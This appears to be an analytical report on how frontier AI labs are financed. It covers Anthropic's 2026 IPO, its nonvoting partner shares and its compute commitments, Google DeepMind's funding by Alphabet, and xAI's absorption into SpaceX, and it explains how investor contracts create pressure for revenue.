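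Stanciuc (2026) calculates in *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* that this price was 41% above that of the May round. It valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Constantin reports that on the same day, a group of scientists signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Anthropic still sold every share above its intended price range.

News reports gave different totals for the sum raised because they counted different sales:

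| What the figure includes | Total |
|---|---|
| Public offering of 980 million shares | $81.3 billion |
| Public offering plus a private sale to seven companies | $107.3 billion |
| Public offering plus 147 million extra shares | $93.5 billion |
| All three | $119.5 billion |

The extra shares came from an option that let Anthropic's underwriters, the banks that sold the offering to investors, buy up to 15% more shares at the listing price. They used the option in full. Anthropic (2026) published the final totals on 20 November, so reports from the previous two days could not include them. AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026) gives the $81.3 billion in Singapore dollars.

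Anthropic received about $117.6 billion of the $119.5 billion, before fees. Its seven co-founders received the rest, almost $2 billion, by selling 23.6 million of their own shares in the offering, according to IANS's *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

The buyers in the private sale were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the chip companies AMD, Broadcom and Micron, and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. They all sell computing or parts of the hardware behind it, and together they supplied $26 billion, more than a fifth of the total. Amazon did not take part.

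The shares opened on 19 November at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the listing price. If Anthropic had sold the offered shares at the closing price, it would have raised about $15.6 billion more. That gain went to the investors who had bought at $83.

Reports also differ on the company's value at the close. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives $1.75 trillion, while *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives $1.3 trillion at almost the same share price. The higher figure is consistent with a fully diluted count, which includes shares that the company has promised, for example to employees, but not yet issued. The lower figure probably excludes them.

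About a week after the debut, Anthropic's shares traded at roughly $82, below the listing price, but on 1 December they passed $110, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The rise coincided with the company's addition to stock market indexes, which obliges funds that track those indexes to buy its shares. Someone who bought at the opening price would have lost about a quarter of their money within days and then recovered nearly all of it.

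### Why the largest partners cannot vote

Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's largest shareholders, with projected stakes of 14.7% and 13.7% according to the prospectus (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, estimates their combined paper gain at roughly $260 billion.

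Neither company can normally vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), most of the company's ownership is divided between two classes of shares with the same claim on profits. Class A shares, which the public buys, carry one vote each, while Class N shares carry none except where the law requires it. Strategic business partners hold most of the Class N shares, and the seven companies in the private sale also received Class N shares.

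If Amazon and Google held ordinary shares, they could help elect some of the directors of Anthropic, which buys computing from them and competes with their models. Withholding votes from them fits Anthropic's stated aim of balancing profit with its public purpose. It also protects the control of the founders, whose special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

The partners may also benefit from this arrangement, because competition regulators ask whether an investor can influence a rival. In November 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, and closed its inquiry. Google already had no votes or board seat then, so the arrangement predates the listing.

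Nonvoting Class N shares generally convert to voting Class A shares when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer, so Amazon or Google should not have to accept a lower price for them. Even without votes, both companies have influence because they supply Anthropic's computing and resell its models.

### An $80.7 billion loss and a small profit

Anthropic's finances for the first half of 2026 look very different depending on which measure in its accounts is used (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

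| Measure, January to June 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion |
| Cash flow from operations | $3.9 billion gained |
| Adjusted operating result | $1.6 billion profit |
| Operating result | $693 million loss |
| Net result | $80.7 billion loss |

Convertible notes account for $72.4 billion of the net loss. Suppose a lab borrows $1 billion through a note that the lender can exchange for 10 million shares, which works out to $100 a share. If the share price rises to $900, the lender can claim shares worth $9 billion. If the lab records the note at its current value, it must then report an $8 billion loss, even though it hasn't paid anyone. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion between February and May, and the value of its notes rose with it.

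The investors recorded gains for the same reason. Amazon reported $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, according to Nolan. Anthropic's loss does reflect a real cost to its other shareholders, because the noteholders dilute them by receiving shares for much less than they are worth. But the loss used no cash and is almost no guide to whether selling Claude is profitable.

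The operating result is a better guide to that, and it was still a loss. Anthropic made a profit only on its adjusted measure, which excludes the shares it pays to employees and certain charitable gifts. Issuing shares to staff dilutes the other owners, so investors have good reason to count it as a cost. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable, which is true of its cash flow and adjusted result but not its operating result.

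Mowshowitz gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, more than in the whole first half and 45% above the second quarter. But the adjusted operating margin, which is profit as a share of revenue, fell from 19% to 11%. By those figures, adjusted profit dropped from about $2.2 billion to $1.8 billion.

Anthropic was still in a much stronger position than OpenAI, which had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter. Their revenues are harder to compare, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through partners.

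By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141 billion since its founding and still had $131 billion before the listing. The proceeds bring that to nearly $250 billion. Anthropic can therefore go longer than OpenAI without another funding round, but its compute commitments exceed that sum, and it warned investors in the prospectus that it expected its losses to continue.

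## What changes when the money comes from a parent company, as at Google DeepMind and xAI?

Google DeepMind and xAI both began with outside investors and later became part of much larger companies. A parent can cover a lab's losses with the profits of another business, so the lab doesn't have to win over new investors every year. The parent can also set the lab's budget, merge it with other teams and tell it what to build.

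### Google buys DeepMind

DeepMind's early backers included Founders Fund, the venture firm that Peter Thiel co-founded, and Horizons Ventures, which invests for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. Musk and Tallinn also bought shares. DeepMind had no product on sale, and press reports suggest it had raised little more than $50 million when Google agreed to buy it in January 2014.

Neither Google nor DeepMind published the price Google paid for the lab. Most reports put it between $400 million and $650 million, and Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind’s Autonomy Bid* gives $600 million. Facebook had also held talks about buying DeepMind. As part of the deal, Google promised to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology, but the two companies declined to say who sat on it.

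After the sale, DeepMind's losses fell on Google and later on Alphabet. DeepMind's British accounts show a loss of £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019. Alphabet also forgave about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. In 2020 DeepMind reported its first profit, £44 million, after its revenue tripled to £826 million. That revenue came from selling research to other Alphabet companies. Since Alphabet owned both the seller and the buyers, the profit is poor evidence that the research could have paid for itself on the open market.

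An independent lab with losses like these would have had to convince investors of its future sales before each funding round. DeepMind spent those years on programs that played the board game Go and on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and did not offer the public a chatbot. It made AlphaFold freely available in 2021.

### Why the talks about independence failed

DeepMind's senior managers negotiated with Google for years over an independent legal structure, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that the options included a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. The founders thought that no single corporation should own AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build.

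Google ended the talks in April 2021, and Hassabis told the staff on a video call. Fudzilla (2021) reports that he also said an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its applications. The founders had wanted an ethics board in 2014 as a check on Google, their new owner. The 2021 board included Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who by then worked for Google, and DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, was due to join.

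DeepMind's managers had little to bargain with. Google owned all the shares and paid the bills, so it could decline their request. The founders had accepted Google's money in full before the dispute began, and no regulator had a say. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, by contrast, had to satisfy two state attorneys general.

The failure also shows how much control a parent company gains by funding a lab. Google was able to end the discussion about DeepMind's legal form by itself, which no investor in OpenAI or Anthropic has ever been able to do with either lab. As far as published accounts show, Google did not threaten to withhold funding.

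### How the lab took charge of Gemini

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. Google Brain's researchers had helped invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all current chatbots. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined lab, Google DeepMind.

The lab's responsibilities grew in stages:

- In December 2023 Google released the first Gemini models, which the merged lab had led the work on.
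- In April 2024 Google moved more of its model-building teams into the lab, along with a group that worked on responsible AI.
- In October 2024 it moved the team behind the Gemini app there too. That team had previously belonged to the division that ran Google Search, and the app was the successor to Bard, the chatbot that Google had launched hurriedly in early 2023.

Before the merger, DeepMind could develop a system and leave other parts of Google to decide whether to release it. By the end of 2024, one organisation was training the models, testing them and running the consumer app. This may help safety researchers, who now work closer to the product. It also makes the lab's leaders responsible for both the app's growth and its safety.

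Google has also become more guarded about the lab's research. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers to keep competitors from benefiting from them immediately. A lab with outside investors might have done the same, and OpenAI had already stopped publishing many technical details of its models.

Google did not need to raise money, so a funding round cannot explain the merger. Chatbots threatened Google Search, which brings in most of Alphabet's advertising revenue, and Alphabet's shareholders knew this. Competition and investor pressure therefore both favoured the merger. But Google's response suggests that a lab can hurry even when it has plenty of cash.

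### What Alphabet spends on AI

Alphabet's capital spending, the money it puts into long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips, came to $91.4 billion in 2025. In February 2026, Alphabet forecast that it would spend $175 billion to $185 billion that year. The lower figure is over 40% more than OpenAI's $122 billion round. Alphabet did not have to sell any part of Google DeepMind to raise the money.

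Google DeepMind shares this computing power with Search, YouTube and Alphabet's cloud customers, who include Anthropic. Outsiders cannot easily tell what the lab costs, because Alphabet reports the expense of developing its general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities", together with other shared costs. Investors who think Gemini loses too much money therefore have no published figure for its losses.

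Alphabet made a net profit of about $132 billion in 2025, most of it from advertising. Its operations brought in about $165 billion of cash, which is less than it planned to spend on capital projects in 2026. As a result, it has begun to borrow more heavily, and in February 2026 it sold a 100-year bond. Alphabet's profitable existing business lets it borrow cheaply, which OpenAI cannot do.

### The partnership with Apple

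In a joint statement on 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year deal under which Apple would base the next generation of its AI models on Gemini and Google's cloud technology (Google, 2026). The models would power new features on Apple's devices, including a more personalised Siri, which Apple planned to release that year.

Apple and Google did not disclose the price of their AI deal. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) repeats its earlier report that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year. That would cover less than 1% of Alphabet's forecast capital spending. It is also far less than the $20 billion that Google paid Apple in 2022, according to court documents, to be the default search engine in Apple's browser.

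AppleInsider (2026) reports that Google will not receive Apple users' data under the deal. The AI features run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for requests too demanding for a phone. Google therefore gains little money and no data it can use for advertising. The main benefits are probably that Gemini reaches people who never open a Google app, and that no rival has the same position on the iPhone.

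A lab that had to justify its next valuation might have been less willing to accept so little revenue for its best technology, or it might have wanted the deal even more because Apple's name would impress investors. Apple also controls when the new Siri comes out and how it behaves, so neither Google DeepMind nor its parent makes the release decision for Siri users.

### xAI's years as an independent company

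Musk set up xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation, and announced the company that July. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that xAI had given up this status by 9 May 2024 without announcing the change. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI, alleging that it had put profit ahead of its founding mission.

xAI completed a $6 billion funding round less than three weeks after that date. The timing makes it plausible that investors preferred an ordinary company, but no published document shows that they asked for the change. Musk may equally have wanted to be rid of a legal duty that brought him no advantage.

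The table gives xAI's larger deals, with sums and valuations from company announcements and press reports.

| Date | Deal | New money | Value placed on xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Sale of shares | $6 billion | $24 billion |
| December 2024 | Sale of shares | $6 billion | $45 billion to $50 billion |
| March 2025 | Merger with X, paid in shares | None | $80 billion |
| July 2025 | Shares and debt in equal parts | $10 billion | Not announced |
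| January 2026 | Funding round | $20 billion | About $230 billion |
| February 2026 | Purchase by SpaceX, paid in shares | None | $250 billion |

The investors included Valor Equity Partners, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, Fidelity, state funds from Qatar and Abu Dhabi, and the chip companies Nvidia and AMD. Several of them also own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic.

In March 2025, xAI merged with X, formerly Twitter, which Musk had bought for $44 billion in 2022. The deal valued X at $33 billion after subtracting $12 billion of debt. Grok gained a large audience and a constant supply of posts to learn from, while X's investors exchanged their shares in a network that had lost advertisers for shares in a fast-growing AI company. Musk controlled both companies, so no independent buyer tested either company's valuation.

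Musk's other companies were investing in xAI before SpaceX bought it. SpaceX reportedly put in $2 billion in 2025, and Tesla agreed to invest another $2 billion in January 2026. Tesla's stake in xAI has since become a stake of less than 1% in SpaceX.

### SpaceX takes over the debts

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, paying entirely in its own shares. The deal reportedly valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and gave xAI's owners about a fifth of the combined company. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) gives the purpose as orbital data centres, which would be solar-powered satellites carrying AI chips. SpaceX hopes to launch the first as early as 2028.

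Being bought by SpaceX made xAI's borrowing much cheaper. In March 2026 SpaceX took out a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to last until the borrower finds longer-term finance, to repay debts of both xAI and X. These included xAI notes that carried interest of 12.5%. The new loan's interest rate was 4.58% at the end of that month, according to SpaceX's amended prospectus, the *S-1/A*. For every $1 billion of those notes, the annual interest fell from $125 million to about $46 million. Lenders accepted the lower rate because they now had a claim on a company with rockets, government contracts and a profitable satellite internet service, not because they thought better of Grok.

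The lenders imposed conditions in return. SpaceX could not sell Starlink, its internet service, to an outside buyer. Its debt, after subtracting most of its cash, could not exceed 3.75 times its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and certain other items. That ratio was roughly 2.6 at the end of March, based on figures in the prospectus, though the loan contract defines earnings in its own way. SpaceX also had to put the proceeds of a stock market listing towards the loan within six months of receiving them.

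The listing followed on 12 June and raised $75 billion. SpaceX told investors that it would use the money to expand its AI computing as well as its rockets and satellites. It had taken on a lab that was spending far more than it earned, and a public offering was the most obvious way to pay for it. The loan did not force SpaceX to list in June, since it was not due until September 2027.

SpaceX also guarantees leases that xAI signed when it was an independent company. Under three contracts, xAI rents computing equipment from Valor for a total of about $20.2 billion. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board, and Valor is also an investor in the company.

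### What Starlink's profits pay for

SpaceX reports its AI business, which includes Grok, X and the data centres, as a separate segment. In 2025 the segment had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.4 billion. The loss was four times that of 2024, mainly because research and development costs rose from $1.2 billion to $5.1 billion.

According to SpaceX, substantially all of the segment's revenue in 2023 and 2024 came from advertising, subscriptions and data licensing on X, rather than from Grok. At the end of March 2026, about 117 million people a month used Grok's AI features, but only 1.9 million paid for a Grok subscription. Another 4.4 million paid for an X subscription.

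SpaceX and xAI were separate companies in 2025. Apart from SpaceX's investment, xAI funded itself that year by borrowing and selling shares. SpaceX's accounts for 2025 combine the two companies retrospectively, which can give the impression that Starlink was already supporting xAI.

Even in the combined figures, Starlink could not have paid for AI. The segment that includes Starlink had adjusted earnings of $7.2 billion, before depreciation and stock-based pay, and spent $4.2 billion on its own satellites and equipment, leaving $3 billion. The rocket business needed about $3.2 billion more than it earned, which would have used up that surplus, and the AI business needed about $14 billion. Capital spending on AI alone, at $12.7 billion, was more than all the share capital SpaceX had raised for rockets and Starlink since 2002.

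The position changed quickly after the merger.

| Period | AI revenue | Operating profit of the Starlink segment | Operating result of SpaceX | Capital spending of SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.2 billion | $4.4 billion | $2.6 billion loss | $20.7 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $0.8 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.9 billion loss | $10.1 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $2.6 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.1 billion loss | $18.4 billion |
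| July to September 2026 | $7.6 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.8 billion profit | $19.6 billion |

SpaceX's AI segment lost $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $1.26 billion in the second. In the third, SpaceX's total operating profit was about $0.4 billion higher than the Starlink segment's. If the rocket business lost money again, as it had in the two previous quarters, the AI segment must have made an operating profit.

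Much of the new revenue comes from renting out computers. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists Anthropic and Google among the companies that lease capacity from SpaceX, whose AI segment also gained from the purchase of Cursor, a coding tool. SpaceX can therefore report rapid growth in AI even if Grok gains no new users. In the short run, this should reduce the pressure on Grok to make money. It could also tempt SpaceX to rent out chips that xAI would otherwise use to train its models.

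Capital spending still far exceeds these profits. SpaceX spent about $48 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026, over nine times the Starlink segment's operating profit. AI accounted for $16.4 billion of the third-quarter total, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). The article also quotes the analyst Craig Moffett, who thinks the expansion needs customers from outside the technology industry.

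For now, money from the listing has filled the gap. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its latest quarterly report, shows cash of $51.3 billion at the end of September. Without other income, that would pay for less than three more quarters of capital spending at the latest rate. Analysts cited by Gerut expect capital spending to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028, and SpaceX's debt to reach $350 billion by 2029.

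### Two kinds of parent

Because Alphabet funds Google DeepMind, the lab faces almost none of the investor pressure that comes with raising money. It doesn't have to time a product for a funding round or defend a valuation of its own, and Alphabet has enough cash that a slow launch is unlikely to leave the lab unable to pay for computing.

SpaceX has given xAI less protection from investor pressure than Google has given DeepMind. SpaceX replaced xAI's expensive loans with a cheaper one and ended its search for venture capital, but SpaceX has to raise large sums itself. The pressure has moved from xAI's managers to SpaceX's, and Musk still faces it because he runs both companies.

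SpaceX's shares fell 12% in August after its first results as a listed company, even though revenue beat forecasts. Barchart attributes the fall to increased AI spending. Peers calculated in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises* that the company used up $16 billion of cash in a quarter when it took in $7.8 billion of revenue. Early shareholders were also about to gain the right to sell some of their shares, which Fortune (2026) warned could push the price down further.

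SpaceX's capital spending was higher in the next quarter than in the one that had alarmed investors. Musk could ignore them because he controls most of the votes, as Alphabet's founders do at their company, and because SpaceX had just raised $75 billion. One quarter is too short to tell how he would respond to a long decline, especially if he needed to sell more shares.

Both parents also want things from their labs that a venture fund would not. Alphabet needs Gemini to protect Search and attract cloud customers. SpaceX needs a reason to launch far more satellites, and orbital data centres would provide one. It also plans to build Grok further into X, where advertisers already use it to design campaigns, and to turn more X users into paying subscribers with new features. These include Imagine, an image generator that made about 10 billion images a month in early 2026 and was behind a scandal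 over sexualised pictures.

A parent company may want a particular product even if the lab would make more money from a different one. That preference can slow a release or speed it up. Google had a reason to be careful with chatbots before 2023, since they could draw people away from the search pages where it sells advertisements.

Alphabet also has a financial interest in labs that compete with Google DeepMind. Google is a longtime investor in SpaceX, xAI's parent, and now buys computing from it, so Alphabet profits if SpaceX does well, just as it does from Anthropic. The effect on competition between Gemini and Grok is unclear. Alphabet's share of SpaceX is small compared with what it could lose in Search, so it probably has little effect on how fast Google releases its own products.

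A lab inside a larger company also needs its parent's consent to bring in another backer. OpenAI could add new investors alongside Microsoft, but Google DeepMind and xAI cannot do so on their own. SpaceX tells investors in its prospectus that it may cut spending on data centres and move the money to its other businesses if conditions change. xAI's managers therefore have to show that Grok is a better use of the money than a new rocket. SpaceX is also considering a combination with Tesla, which would add cars and robots to the competing uses for that money.

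## How do investment and computing contracts create a need for revenue?

SpaceX can move money from Grok to rockets if Grok disappoints. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company that can shift money between businesses, and they have already committed much of their future spending in contracts with their own investors. The staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, examined OpenAI's contracts with its investor Microsoft and Anthropic's contracts with its investors Amazon and Google.

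In a January 2025 report, the staff found that the cloud companies had obtained large stakes in the labs. Some also had a share of the labs' revenue, exclusive rights, or a right to be consulted on certain decisions. The labs had agreed to spend much of the invested money on the investor's cloud services. The staff worried mainly that labs would struggle to change suppliers and that the cloud companies would see confidential information. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, and they did not study product releases. But the terms they described all affect how much a lab has to sell, and the sums have since grown much larger.

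### Paying for computers that nobody uses

Under a compute commitment, a lab promises to spend a minimum amount with a cloud provider, rather than paying only for what it uses as an ordinary customer does. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). If it spends less, it must pay Google the difference, which the industry calls a true-up.

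Suppose a lab commits to spending $10 billion on computing in a year, but loses customers and needs only $7 billion worth. It still has to pay the full $10 billion, even though its revenue has fallen. Using the spare capacity adds almost nothing to that bill, so selling any product that brings in some money is better than leaving the machines idle. The lab could, for example, cut its prices or release a feature it had held back for lack of computing power.

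Labs sign multi-year computing contracts partly because short-term computing costs more. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing under short-term commitments, at much higher prices than it pays under its multi-year contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this spending and a $2 billion charge for matching charitable donations were the main reasons for the quarter's operating loss. The company had made an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. A lab that avoids long commitments may therefore need more revenue to pay for the same amount of computing.

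At a conference in December 2025, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic has to order computing capacity years before it knows what demand will be. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. He said the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026)). If Anthropic's forecasts are sound, its commitments should rarely put it under financial pressure. But a lab that has always grown quickly has little experience on which to base its forecast of a bad year.

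### Money that depends on an event

The pressure from a conditional installment depends on who controls the condition. OpenAI could have obtained Amazon's $35 billion by going public or by reaching an undisclosed milestone that several news outlets took to be artificial general intelligence. That $35 billion would cover nearly ten months of OpenAI's adjusted operating losses at the third-quarter rate.

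A listing condition affects products indirectly, because a company that wants to go public needs accounts and a growth record that will persuade investors. This gives it a reason to launch products that add users or sales before listing. A technical milestone would instead reward OpenAI for building a more capable system, even if it never offered that system to the public. Amazon had paid in full by the end of July 2026, so this tranche could have influenced OpenAI for about five months at most.

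Some of Anthropic's funding is also conditional. Google's April offer made $30 billion dependent on milestones, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) describes Amazon's additional $20 billion as dependent on milestones too. If any of these milestones were based on sales, Anthropic would have a direct reason to sell more.

### Giving up a share of revenue

OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, up to a total of $38 billion. It therefore has to earn $1.25 for every dollar it can spend on anything else. These payments fall when sales fall, so they are less dangerous in a bad year than a commitment to buy computing power.

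A revenue share can still make a profitable product lose money. Suppose a chatbot subscription costs $20 a month and the lab spends $17 on serving each subscriber. The lab makes $3 without a revenue share, but loses $1 if it must give an investor 20% of the price, or $4. To break even, it has to charge $21.25, spend less on serving the subscriber or earn more from them in another way, perhaps through advertising. OpenAI's revenue-share payments are capped, so this effect would eventually end for OpenAI.

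### Exclusivity

An exclusive contract limits where a lab can buy computing or sell its models. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier until January 2025, and rival cloud companies could not resell OpenAI's main models until April 2026. A business that kept its data on Amazon's cloud had a reason to choose Claude, which Amazon offered. OpenAI may therefore have relied more on ChatGPT, which it could sell directly to anyone.

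Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which cleared Google's partnership with Anthropic, also reviewed whether Amazon's partnership with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI amounted to mergers. In September 2024 it found that Amazon's partnership was too small for UK merger rules to apply. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since taken outright control, so there was no new merger to investigate.

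These decisions were about who controlled the labs, so they are of little use for judging the labs' need for revenue. A lab can owe its supplier $100 billion even if the supplier does not control it.

Anthropic has avoided depending on one supplier. It developed software that divides its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). But its suppliers also compete with it, and Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first. Parekh reports that Anthropic has already asked its large cloud partners for more capacity than they were willing to provide.

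Anthropic leases data centres and chips from other companies through a programme called Anthropic Direct. This reduces its reliance on competitors but adds to its long-term bills. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five-year leases, before interest.

### How a dollar returns to its investor

In circular financing, an investor's money comes back to it as payment for its own products. Suppose a chip maker buys $1 of new shares in a lab, and the lab spends that dollar on chips that cost 30 cents to make. (In practice, a cloud company often buys the chips and rents them to the lab.)

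| | Chip maker | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| After the investment | Has paid $1 and owns $1 of shares | Has $1 of cash |
| After the purchase | Has its $1 back, less the 30 cents | Has $1 of chips and no cash |
| What the accounts show | $1 of sales and 70 cents of gross profit | $1 of equipment, and more shares in issue |

No outside customer has paid anything yet. If the lab earns $2 from the public with these chips, the arrangement has worked much like a loan from a supplier. If it earns 20 cents, the shares will probably lose value, and the chip maker's sales figures will have overstated demand.

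The lab does not have to repay the investor's money, so spending it on that investor's services creates only a limited need for revenue. The pressure is greater when the lab promises to spend more with an investor than the investor has provided. The table compares what each investor has paid or offered with what the lab has agreed to spend on that investor's services. It leaves out the shares that Google and Microsoft bought when Anthropic listed, and Microsoft's part in OpenAI's 2026 round.

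| Investor and lab | Investment, including conditional sums | Lab's agreed spending | Spending per dollar invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and OpenAI | $50 billion | $100 billion | $2 |
| Google and Anthropic | About $43 billion | At least $121.3 billion | $2.80 |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $33 billion | At least $110 billion | $3.30 |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | $5 billion | At least $44.9 billion | $9 |
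| Microsoft and OpenAI | About $13 billion | $250 billion | $19 |

Even if OpenAI returned Amazon's whole investment to Amazon, it would still need another $50 billion from customers or other investors. In 2025 alone, OpenAI paid Microsoft more than the roughly $13 billion Microsoft had invested in it since 2019.

Some investors are also customers of the labs they fund. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Microsoft and SoftBank together provided about 9% of OpenAI's revenue in 2025, so sales to investors cannot explain most of OpenAI's growth.

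Suppliers have also started to guarantee debts. One financing company borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps make those chips, guaranteed $29 billion of the debt. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, Broadcom might have to repay the lenders. The guarantee makes the chips easier to finance, but Anthropic must pay the rent even if its sales are weak.

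### What Anthropic owes

In September 2026, AllMind could find only about $180 billion of compute commitments in Anthropic's own announcements. The company's prospectus revealed commitments of at least $475 billion for cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

The table shows what other readers of the prospectus counted.

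| Total | Reported by | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of signed deals, plus an estimate for extra capacity from 2028 to 2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | Parekh | About $450 billion of cloud contracts, more than $160 billion of chip leases and up to $150 billion still under negotiation |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | Probably cloud contracts plus all leases that had not yet started |
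| $895.4 billion | Rijo | Purchases and leases in the amended prospectus of 2 November |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | The same categories in the amendment of 10 November |

Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that by the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Adding the $475 billion of cloud contracts gives about $796 billion, which accounts for the figure near $800 billion. Some of the leases are for power rather than chips and run for 20 years.

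The $900.9 billion total may be too low. Sean notes that the table of obligations leaves out Google chips for 2028 to 2031 that Anthropic expects to cost $125 billion to $150 billion. Including these chips would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

### How fast Anthropic has to grow

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, or $32.6 billion a year at the same rate. Most of its cloud contracts last seven to ten years. If the commitments are spread evenly over eight years, the $475 billion comes to about $59 billion a year, or 1.8 times the annualized revenue, and the $750 billion comes to about $94 billion a year, or 2.9 times.

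Revenue at those multiples would cover only computing. In the second quarter, Anthropic had a little over $2 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing. To keep computing at half of revenue, it would need revenue at 3.6 times its first-half rate in the smaller case and 5.8 times in the larger.

Anthropic has already closed some of this gap. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, equivalent to $67.8 billion a year, which exceeds the $59 billion annual cloud bill. The bill will vary from year to year, and the November amendment gives a better schedule. The last column below assumes that computing costs stay at 58% of revenue, as in the third quarter.

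| Period | Total due | Average per year | Annual revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion | $122 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion | $202 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion | $52 billion |

To average $202 billion a year in revenue over the middle period, Anthropic would need roughly three times its third-quarter rate. The midpoint of that period is two and three-quarter years after the midpoint of the third quarter, so revenue would have to grow by about 49% a year. Growth of 22% a year would be enough to cover the computing bill, but would leave nothing for staff or other costs.

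Growth of 49% a year would be much slower than Anthropic's recent growth, with revenue up 47% in one quarter and twelvefold in a year. But most of the increase has to come early, since revenue in the first 12 months would need to average 80% more than the third-quarter rate. The schedule is also only a minimum. If demand grows as Anthropic hopes, it will have to buy more computing, much of it for training new models.

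Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has committed to spend on computing. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and many contracts let customers leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Even if Anthropic earned all of that in the 12 months from October, it would cover only 15% of the computing bill for that period.

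Anthropic warned investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. This warning alone is weak evidence that managers feel under pressure, because a prospectus lists every serious risk, partly to protect the company from lawsuits. Anthropic's sales terms are better evidence. Kahn reports that it increasingly offers businesses lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums that they cannot cancel. Anthropic has made the same kind of commitment to its own suppliers.

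Parekh adds that two customers accounted for about a fifth of first-half revenue, and that Microsoft and Meta have reduced their spending on Claude. Losing one large customer could therefore leave Anthropic with a lot of unused computing capacity.

### Which commitments Anthropic can cancel

| Contract | Size | Ends | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Anthropic must pay any shortfall |
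| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the problem |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | June 2033 | If Microsoft breaches the contract, or for any block of capacity it has not delivered |
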